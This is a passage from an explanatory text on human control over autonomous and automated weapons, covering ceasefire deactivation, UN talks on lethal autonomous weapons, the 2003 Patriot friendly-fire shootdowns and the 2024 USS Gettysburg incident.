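A ceasefire is especially difficult to enforce on a weapon with no receiver. Suppose a radar-hunting munition launches at 10:00 with fuel for six hours, and a ceasefire takes effect at noon. At 13:00 an enemy crew switches on a radar, perhaps to check that the other side is keeping the ceasefire, and the munition dives on it. The radar is in the right area, the time limit has not expired, and the signal matches the target library. The commander wanted to weaken the enemy's air defences for a campaign that ended an hour earlier, but nobody made the attack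 conditional on the fighting still being under way.

Even a perfect encoding of Article 57(2)(b) might miss this case, because the article doesn't mention ceasefires and a radar is military by nature. The article arguably covers the case anyway. The ICRC points out that an object stops being a military objective if destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage. But a general who expects the ceasefire to collapse could still see an advantage in destroying the radar, and software that relied on a list of military objects would still treat it as a target.

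A strike on one radar during an armistice could restart the fighting. The Hague Regulations of 1907 let a side denounce an armistice after a serious violation, and in urgent cases resume fighting at once. The enemy could not easily tell whether the strike was deliberate or came from a munition that nobody could recall.

Commanders can prevent this if they know about the ceasefire early enough:

last safe launch = start of ceasefire − longest possible flight

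Negotiators signed the Korean armistice at 10:00 on 27 July 1953, and it took effect at 22:00. An army with munitions that fly for up to six hours could have kept launching until 16:00 and still met the deadline. If a ceasefire starts immediately, the last safe launch time has already passed. The only protection then is a receiver that can accept a cancel order, or a flight limit so short that both sides can agree to wait until any munitions in the air have come down.

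The other defaults share a weakness, because a drone has to know where it is to return or to fly to a chosen place to land or explode. Armies often jam satellite navigation as well as radio links, so the drone may lose its position just when it needs to find the river or empty field that planners picked for its destruction. Matching camera images to stored maps can help, but a map may show an empty field where there is now a refugee camp.

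It would be better for the default to depend on the stage of flight. A drone that is still searching could leave the jammed area and try to restore the link, then fly to a disposal site if that fails. Once the pilot has marked a target, the drone could continue only if it will hit within, say, ten seconds of its last contact with the pilot, and otherwise turn away. Without a time limit, the pilot's silence would count as consent. Permission to fire in missile defence expires for the same reason.

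The ten-second limit restricts how far the drone can fly after losing its link. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers about 280 metres in ten seconds. If the jammer cuts the link a kilometre from the target, the drone needs 36 seconds to arrive, so it would always turn away and the jammer would protect the target completely. Each extra second gives the drone another 28 metres of reach, but also adds a second in which nobody can stop it. Crews under attack will probably want a longer limit than a lawyer would. A commander should choose the limit before launch rather than leave it at the software's default.

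### Deactivation in the UN talks

A group of government experts (GGE) has been discussing rules for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, called for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. It also asked states to ensure that weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms.

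The ICRC wants deactivation by a human, with self-destruction for weapons that don't allow it. Because the draft says "and/or", it would accept either, so a munition that nobody could reach for six hours would comply if it self-destructed at the end. The draft also used "should" for these measures. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the text did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack human control.

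The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after changes that Austria described as last-minute and partly fundamental. At the review conference in November, the convention's 128 member countries gave the group two more years to draft an international instrument. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), so the conference settled on "elaborate". States will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient.

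Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". A person who approves a launch is involved in the decision, so Bessent's version would allow a munition that nobody can reach afterwards. China's version might prohibit such a munition, if "always" includes the hours after launch.

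## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of a human veto

Soldiers were at the controls both times a US Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van, and its crew can run it in two modes. John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each attack, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator vetoes the attack. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's efforts after the shootdowns to make Patriot crews more vigilant.

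### The Tornado

The Patriots' job was to stop Iraq's tactical (short-range) ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry. It gives this sequence:

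1. Ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, and it worked. It later failed, probably because it lost power. The cockpit had no warning for some power failures, so the airmen didn't know.
2. The Tornado returned from Iraq and began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base, following the published speeds and heights.
3. The descent fitted the Patriot computer's stored description of an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.
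4. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply.
5. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, so the crew launched. The missile hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet.

The RAF inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first detection and the appearance of the missile symbol. A minute might allow a quick call to someone with a better view of the airspace, but ten seconds is hardly enough to read the screen.

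But this crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), judges that this relay was too slow to confirm an aircraft's identity during what looked like a missile attack.

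The inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that held fire during a real attack could have lost its radar.

### What the classification criteria admitted

Because radar cannot recognise an anti-radiation missile directly, the Patriot computer compared each track's flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply, with a set of criteria. These criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were, according to the RAF inquiry, "very broad". Nobody had tailored them to the threats expected in Iraq, and the inquiry concluded they should have been much tighter.

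In simplified form, the specification gap was:

- **What commanders wanted:** fire in self-defence if the object is an anti-radiation missile attacking the battery.
- **What the criteria admitted:** any object that flies like one of the world's anti-radiation missiles and gives no friendly IFF reply.

A friendly jet descending with a dead transponder fits the second description but not the first.

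Sanders's ten rules for missile defence left out self-defence. The Patriot crews had a self-defence rule, but it depended on the computer's label. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence. The crew could follow the rules and still kill two allies because the rules required no check on the label beyond the missing IFF reply.

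The crew could have narrowed the criteria by hand. According to McCarthy, operators could enter them in on-screen tables, and headquarters could have sent instructions by voice through the neighbouring battery, but it never did. Narrower criteria might have missed a missile that Iraq had bought in secret, but with tens of thousands of friendly flights overhead, that risk was probably worth taking.

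IFF was supposed to compensate for this weakness. The inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, which McCarthy describes as a lost double-check. But if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, it presumably would not have replied in either mode.

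The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode of IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even if they mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in every million observations, two million observations would produce two mistakes.

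The airmen had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but they could use it only if they knew it was broken, and the cockpit instruments couldn't detect the fault. Planners had also set the return procedures without considering where the Patriots were. A corridor that kept descending aircraft away from the batteries would have protected the Tornado even if its transponder didn't reply, and the Defense Science Board recommended such corridors.

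### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, some commanders wanted a second check before each launch. Hawley explains that their batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put the launchers on standby. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for an attack. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

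The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it approaches its target. The seeker detected the F/A-18 and no ballistic missile.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the radar followed | A real aircraft | A false track, by Hawley's account |
| Label on the screen | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| What started the launch | The crew fired in self-defence | An order to ready the launchers |
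| Specification gap | The criteria fitted a friendly jet | "Ready" meant "prepare" to the director, but the system would then fire |

The standby arrangement required a human action before a launch, but the director didn't understand that action as permission to fire. Explicitly asking the director to approve an attack on a particular target would have removed this misunderstanding. Such a request would have helped less in the Tornado shootdown, because that crew decided to fire.

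Official and later accounts disagree about how the F/A-18 was shot down. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version, in which operators mistook the jet itself for a missile and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Hawley also wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the jet, but in 2017 he described a false track. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), which relies partly on unnamed Army sources, supports Hawley's account of the launch, in which the order to ready the launchers set off an automatic sequence. It also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which makes the disagreement hard to resolve.

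### Agreement and delay

According to Central Command, one battery reported a missile, the command centre designated the track as a missile, and a second battery then detected it too. This agreement made everyone "increasingly confident". Sanders's first rule, written six years later, would have permitted a shot based on intercept data from three sources.

Agreement among sources is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If three sources each have an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a false missile, all three will be wrong about once in a million cases. If the same interference affects all three, they could all be wrong in one case in 100. Requiring a third source would then add almost no protection.

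More time did help at another battery about 100 miles to the south, according to Riggs. Its officers saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 in White's flight change to a missile. They had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. Operators could press a tab to see whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The battery that fired on White launched its missiles before its operators could check this.

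The next day, the screen at the battery involved in White's death showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery's officers had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Crews could refuse to fire, at least when they had reason to doubt the screen and time to act on that doubt.

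Patriot also lets an operator abort an interceptor in flight, so a veto was technically possible even after the launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting, because the board thought there was enough evidence at the time to end the attack. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias. To abort in time, someone had to realise that the target was an F/A-18, and the launch crew probably never knew this. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

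### "Undisciplined automation" and misuse

Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading investigation records, interviewing experts and watching Patriot crews train. It traced the shootdowns to two broad problems. Designers had practised "undisciplined automation", automating functions without enough thought about how this would affect operators' performance. Crews had then misused the automation by relying on it too much.

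The operators' job consisted largely of the tasks engineers had not automated. Nobody had paid much attention to whether people could do that job, how to train them for it, or how it would affect the reliability of the decisions the crew and computer made together.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. That region was fairly uncluttered, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, but its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an attack that was under way.

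When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles left too little time for people to handle every step, so crews used the mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the Army's satisfaction with Patriot's performance led it to trust the automatic mode too much.

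There were many warnings. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information never reached operator training. According to an internal Army report, a battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the 2003 invasion, but nobody told units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org found the report on an Army website, and Riggs quotes it. Riggs was in a Patriot operations centre in Kuwait when a contractor burst in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" at soldiers watching a missile symbol. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

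The Army had helped teach Patriot crews automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Its air-defence culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of drills that crews could memorise, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Army investigators called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

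Trusting the screen was an especially bad rule in a war with so few enemy missiles, because even rare errors could have made most warnings false, as with the drone looking for a few combatants among many civilians. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while one false alarm per 4,000 friendly sorties would have produced about ten false alarms. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft.

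Boredom made the operators' task even harder. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has watched a screen all day without incident has to work out what is happening first, and that may take all the time available.

Hawley had warned about many of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had some interest in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but found that the largely automatic operating method suited heavy missile attacks rather than the crowded skies of 2003. It also found that air-defence systems shared information so poorly that a battery could be "very much alone".

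### What changed after 2003

Immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. No Patriot fired again in that war, but no more Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived, so the war did not test whether the Air Force could have approved a shot in time. Hawley thought the Air Force often could not, and reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

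The RAF inquiry recommended more research into IFF failures and better airspace coordination. The commander who reviewed it added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check after take-off and that the cockpit should warn of every kind of IFF failure. These warnings would help pilots use the existing procedure for a broken IFF.

A new Patriot feature called Weapon Safe replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that the feature requires operators to explicitly consent to each attack. Switching launchers to "ready" therefore no longer leads to an automatic launch. But the crew's consent is useful only if they have a way to question the label on the screen.

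The Army also tried a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level to give the people making the decision a fuller picture than two soldiers in a van could get. In 2006 tests of the center and new software, Hawley's team still found that simulated friendly-fire incidents were "all-too-frequent." The team also found that the test unit was poorly trained, so it was hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the new design.

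Training later included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the courses were not much longer and that the Army still moved people out of Patriot jobs before they became expert. Similar mistakes continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He also complained that officials considered a requirement for "positive human control" met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

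### Experiments on approval and veto

Researchers distinguish management by consent, where the machine acts only with a person's approval, from management by exception, where it acts unless a person objects. Most of the experiments used simulated drones, whose operators have more tasks and usually more time than a Patriot crew.

Ruff and colleagues varied the level of automation and the accuracy of the computer's advice in a target-finding task, and measured how many remotely operated vehicles one person could control successfully. Management by consent had clear advantages over both manual control and management by exception.

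An experiment at MIT gave a different result. One operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The researchers compared four levels of computer support, at high and low rates of replanning, and the most automated level, management by exception, performed best on several measures. Related MIT work with simulated drones found evidence of automation bias among operators who used management by exception.

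These results need not contradict each other. Requiring approval delays a machine's attacks even when they are right, while a veto lets wrong attacks through when the operator is too busy to check them. Suppose a computer recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The operator has time to check half of the recommendations, recognises 80 percent of the wrong ones among those checked, and never rejects a right one.

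| Rule | Wrong attacks carried out | Right attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator may veto | 30 | 0 |
| Operator must approve | 5 | 475 |

Under the veto, 25 wrong attacks go ahead unchecked and another five get past the operator. Under the approval rule, only those five wrong attacks go ahead, but half of the right attacks never happen. Which rule looks better depends on how an experimenter scores wrong attacks and missed ones.

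The table's figures also hold only if the operator checks each attack. If operators have learned to trust the system and approve everything, all 50 wrong attacks go ahead under either rule, so an approval button alone might not have saved the Tornado.

A veto also weakens when the operator loses track of events. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) modelled how many drones one person could control, including the time the operator takes to notice a problem and understand it. Across the conditions modelled, these delays cut the predicted number by up to 67 percent. Under management by exception, the drones act without permission, which should remove most of the waiting, but the time lost to poor awareness still cut predicted capacity by 36 percent. If a model that left out this lost time predicted that an operator could manage ten drones, this one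 would predict about six.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied the same arrangement in air traffic control. They taught controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a future system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would manage only the exceptions. Supervisors in such a system face a dilemma over when to step in. Early on, there may be little evidence that anything is wrong, and by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Patriot crews faced a severe form of this dilemma, because a supposed missile kept coming closer while they waited for evidence that it was an aircraft.

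These experiments show that a veto can make a system faster without giving the operator the awareness needed to use it well. They did not measure how often a Patriot crew would stop a mistaken launch, so the 2003 incidents and the tests that followed are better evidence about Patriot itself.

### Approval against fast missiles

Hawley accepts the objection that ballistic missiles may arrive too quickly or in too large a number for operators to approve each interception. In a saturation attack, where an enemy fires many missiles at once, operators who insisted on controlling every shot could be overwhelmed. If a crew needs ten seconds to approve each interception and has one minute before the last useful launch, it can stop at most six missiles, and a seventh gets through even if the crew makes no mistakes.

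This is a good reason to have an automatic mode but a weak reason to use it all the time. Iraq's nine missiles arrived over 30 days, so the number of approvals was manageable, although any one missile could leave very little time for a decision.

One compromise would require approval in normal conditions and switch to automatic when the screen shows more missiles than the crew can handle. This would have been dangerous on 3 April, when one battery displayed 15 missiles at once. A simple count would have switched it to automatic while its tracks were probably friendly aircraft. A person should make the switch, preferably with evidence from a source that doesn't share the battery's errors, such as a launch-detection satellite.

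Officers could also approve firing on a whole raid at once, within a set area and for a few minutes, instead of approving each missile. The computer could do some of the checking before an officer decides. It could compare a target's speed and path with those of a ballistic missile much faster than an operator could find the right tab. This would help with a misclassified aircraft, but perhaps not with a false track, which might show a missile's speed as well as its symbol.

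For self-defence against a single missile, there may be no time for any of this. Commanders then have to decide before the battle whether they would rather risk missing a missile or shooting down a friendly aircraft, and tighten the criteria accordingly. If friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, as they did in 2003, a safe return corridor and criteria fitted to the enemy's actual weapons will probably save more lives than giving an operator ten seconds to veto.

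### The losses over Kuwait in 2026

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the US war with Iran (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). One of the pilots ejected and returned to flying. About a month later, a surface-to-air missile hit his jet over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

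The term "air defences" can cover missile batteries, guns and fighter aircraft, so it doesn't establish that a Patriot fired or whether the weapon was in an automatic mode. Until investigators publish those facts, along with how the Kuwaitis classified the jets and whether the jets replied to IFF, the losses can't count as evidence for or against a human veto.

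## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Like the Patriot crews of 2003, its crew had mistaken friendly jets for missiles. The two airmen in one jet ejected just before it was hit. The missile fired at the other jet passed one or two plane-lengths behind it.

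The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025. The public version has many of its conclusions blacked out, including those about punishment, according to Marine Corps Times, but it still gives a detailed account of officers who could have ordered the cruiser to stop and didn't.

### Conditions a captain can set in advance

Aegis, the combat system on the Gettysburg, connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The captain can load "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules linking a track's properties to a response. The properties include speed, altitude, heading, distance and assigned identity. A simplified rule, with an invented distance, might be:

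if a track is heading for the carrier AND is within 20 miles AND is not identified as friendly, then respond

The captain also chooses how the system responds. If the response is automatic, the ship fires unless somebody stops it. If it is assisted, the system recommends and prepares an attack, but a person has to order it. A rule can also forbid firing, for example on aircraft following a known airline route. The captain can switch rules on and off as the danger changes.

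People ordered the launches. The investigation criticises the captain's decision to shoot, and press accounts of it don't mention an automatic rule. But an automatic rule would have relied on the same tracks and identities that the crew used. The rule above would match a Super Hornet coming in to land, because the jet is heading for the carrier and the ship has it labelled "unknown". With an automatic response, the ship might also have fired on a third Super Hornet, which the crew targeted but did not fire on.

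A minimum target speed could exclude a jet that has slowed to land. But the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who were attacking the ships, also used drones that fly even slower. A rule broad enough to stop both drones and missiles would probably include the jet.

### The lock on friendly targets

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes a built-in stop condition. Before any missile launch, the ship automatically sends the target an encrypted IFF query called Mode 5. If the target sends a valid reply, the system won't fire.

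Super Hornets carry Mode 5, so the lock should have protected them. Eyer's explanation is that some replies got stuck in the ship's command software. The lock could then permit a launch while working exactly as written:

| What happens | What reaches the lock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly jet replies | A valid reply | The ship cannot fire |
| A friendly jet replies, but the message gets stuck | Nothing | The ship can fire |
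| A friendly jet's transponder is broken | Nothing | The ship can fire |
| An enemy missile cannot reply | Nothing | The ship can fire |

Sanders's Policy 10 had the same weakness, because it treated the absence of an override as permission. A safer rule for automatic fire would also test the equipment:

automatic fire allowed = no friendly reply AND IFF has passed a recent test

The crew could test IFF by querying a friendly aircraft whose position they already knew. If IFF failed the test, the captain would have to decide using other evidence. The test would catch a complete breakdown but not every intermittent fault. The Gettysburg's faults were intermittent, so IFF might pass a test at 11:00 and lose a reply at 11:25.

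### The night of 21 December

Marine Corps Times gives the launch times in Zulu time (Greenwich Mean Time), which is three hours behind local time in the Red Sea. The earlier times are presumably in Zulu time too.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group (the carrier, its jets and its escorts) launches planned strikes on the Houthis |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network connecting the ships and jets, is down |
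| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and more jets switch to air defence |
| Shortly before the launches | A helicopter lands on the Gettysburg, which has to reduce its radar coverage |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles at friendly jets |
| From 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's staff receive the first signs of friendly fire, including the radio call "Stop shooting at us" |
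| Almost 11:30 p.m. | The staff's battle watch captain has still not ordered a stop |

The launches followed several hours of defence against missiles and drones, Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours by then, so the long outage alone can't explain the mistake. But the investigation also found "numerous losses of Link 16" in the days and hours before the shootdown, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It also found a problem with the automatic messages through which a jet reports its position and identity.

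The jet that the Gettysburg hit was serving as a tanker. Its crew saw the missile leave the cruiser and thought it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The crew of the other jet, which had recently taken fuel from the tanker, saw the explosion and then another missile launch. They considered ejecting but tried instead to outrun the missile, and watched its motor burn out before it passed behind them.

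### Failures on the cruiser

The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off during the deployment, sometimes showing old data and sometimes not showing Mode 5 at all. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch changed in the cruiser's combat information center while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know about the fault. They therefore had no reason to discount a missing friendly reply.

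Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, anything unknown still flying towards the carrier would probably have been hostile. Their mistake made the "unknown" label much more dangerous than it would have been if they had known friendly jets were still in the air.

The helicopter landing made things worse because ships reduce radar coverage during landings to avoid harming the helicopter. By Eyer's account, at least one operator had already received a valid Mode 5 reply from the tanker. The ship then lost track of the tanker during the landing, and when it detected the tanker again, the crew identified it as a "Vampire", meaning an incoming hostile missile.

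A possible remedy is to mark a new track as "possibly friendly" if it appears where a friendly one recently vanished. The mark could block automatic fire until someone checks the track, but it becomes less useful the longer the friendly track has been missing. A jet flying at 240 knots covers four nautical miles a minute, so after five minutes it could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of where its track vanished. Automatic fire would also be blocked against an enemy missile that appeared inside that circle.

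Eyer describes another missed chance. An operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report got stuck in the command software because of a fault that the Navy's engineers had known about since 2021. Eyer says that Mode 5 replies and Link 16 identity messages got stuck in the same software, so one program could block all three of the ship's ways to recognise a friendly jet.

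Eyer wrote before the Navy released its investigation and does not name his sources. The investigation later confirmed the reduced radar coverage and the IFF and Link 16 problems, which makes his account more credible but doesn't settle every detail.

The captain himself had at least one warning, when he learned that strike jets had switched to air defence. This surprised him, and he called his superiors to raise the concern. But the investigation found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it".

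### Failures on the strike group's staff

The staff had a separate responsibility to supervise the cruiser. Under what the Navy calls command by negation, the cruiser's crew could act unless the strike group's admiral overruled them, so his silence counted as consent. He could also overrule them through the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for him. Eyer writes that either officer could have stopped the attack "with a word".

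The first sign on the carrier that something was seriously wrong came at 11:25, when the strike group's legal adviser noticed "blue tracks", meaning friendly ones, on what the strike group had taken for an enemy missile. News of possible friendly fire then spread among the staff, but according to the investigation, the battle watch captain did not cancel the attack or order "break engage, hold fire, or cease fire" for almost five minutes.

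Eyer also reports that some people on the carrier knew all along that the jet was friendly. One said so on the air-defence radio circuit, but not forcefully or persistently enough to get through. The War Zone adds that calls to cease fire went "ignored or unheard". None of these attempts to stop the shooting had the effect of an order from the battle watch captain.

Some of the staff's failures came earlier. That night's air defence plan had not received full approval, and not every unit involved had a copy. The strike group had also left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed. The Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

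The roles of ship and staff overlapped because the Gettysburg was also the strike group's air-defence commander, so its crew made decisions for the whole group as well as for their own ship. Any stop order from the cruiser would have come from people working with the same mistaken picture. The carrier's staff were better placed to order a stop because they had other sources, including people who recognised the jet.

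### Applying the stop orders

The table uses the definitions in the US armed services' joint manual, which also covers the Navy. It assumes that the order arrives in time and that the crew obeys it.

| Order | The launch at the second jet | A missile already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| ABORT | Prevented, if the order covers that attack | Not covered |
| CEASE ENGAGEMENT | Prevented only if the order specifies that jet's track | Continues |
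| CEASE FIRE | Prevented, whatever the target | Continues |
| HOLD FIRE | Prevented only if the order designates that jet's track | Should be destroyed |

The investigation also mentions "break engage", a naval order to break off an attack. The order would have kept the ship from firing on the second jet if it had been given before the launch and for the right track. If it works like CEASE ENGAGEMENT, it would not have affected a missile in flight.

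CEASE FIRE would have been the best order for preventing the second launch, because the staff could have given it without knowing which other tracks were friendly. If they had recognised only the tanker and ordered HOLD FIRE for its track, the cruiser could still have fired at the jet behind it. But a crew that had learned the Army's narrower meaning of CEASE FIRE might have applied the order only to the tanker.

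HOLD FIRE might have saved a jet from a missile already in the air, because the ship can still affect an SM-2's attack after launch. The missile normally receives course corrections from the ship and, near the end of its flight, follows the ship's radar signal reflected from the target. The ship can also order the missile to destroy itself.

An officer who learned of the mistake between the launches would have needed to give both orders, CEASE FIRE for all targets and HOLD FIRE for the missile heading towards the tanker. A single order that did both would be quicker, but in a real raid it could also destroy missiles on their way to genuine threats.

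The evidence that a stop order worked on the second missile is weak. The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated before impact", which might suggest that somebody on the cruiser used an order like HOLD FIRE. But the crew of the targeted jet said the missile followed them, ran out of fuel and exploded in the water, which wouldn't have required any intervention.

### The seconds available

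Judging by the published times, the staff had between a few seconds and almost two minutes to prevent the second launch. The first signs of trouble reached them at 11:25, and the launches were over by the end of 11:26. The range is wide because both times are rounded to the minute.

In that time, someone had to understand the report, decide to stop the cruiser from firing and get the order through. The investigation found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That criticism is fair if he had close to two minutes, but much harsher if he had only ten seconds.

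The battle watch captain's delay is harder to excuse. Almost five minutes had passed without a stop order, including roughly three minutes or more since the last launch. An order at that point could not have saved either of the first two jets, but it would still have mattered for other friendly aircraft, and the cruiser had already targeted a third.

Saving the tanker would have required even faster action. The first warning reached the staff in the same minute that the launches began, and press accounts don't give the missile's flight time. The airmen knew they were the target once the missile turned towards them, but they could only call on the radio or eject. Even a quicker stop order might have come too late, but identifying the aircraft correctly before launch would have helped them.

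### Enough information, in different places

The investigation concluded that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This seems hard to reconcile with a window of two minutes at most. Fortune (2024) notes that incoming Houthi fire had previously left sailors only seconds to decide.

The finding makes more sense when applied to the whole evening. The crew had hours to report the broken equipment, tell the new watch about it and confirm which jets were still in the air. By Eyer's account, one operator had a friendly reply, another had recognised the jet's radar, and people on the carrier knew whose jet it was. Together they had enough information to identify the jet as friendly, but the captain did not have it when he decided to shoot.

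The Navy expects people to solve this problem through "forceful backup", which means speaking up and persisting when someone is about to make a mistake. The investigators found that the crews had trained for this and that the Navy had certified them, but also that joint training was inadequate and proficiency was poor. One strike group official told them they would have liked a group sail longer than two days, with time to find out what didn't work and try something else. Eyer claims that the Gettysburg's certification performance would have counted as a failure in the 2000s. If he is right, certification was poor evidence that the crew could provide the backup the investigators expected.

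The investigators also wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the crew's understanding. A Business Insider account reposted by Ubiratã Online says the investigators thought fatigue may have played a role, and that there was some confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended. A tired operator can miss information on the screen. So even with enough information and time, the job may have been hard, and another crew in the same condition might also have done it badly.

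According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, the report found people at fault up and down the chain of command, partly because they relied too much on the ship's technology. Hawley found the same automation bias among Patriot crews. The report called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

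The Navy's public summary emphasizes human failures more than technical ones. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion as the contributing factors. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Eyer had worried that the captain would be blamed and wider faults would be left unresolved.

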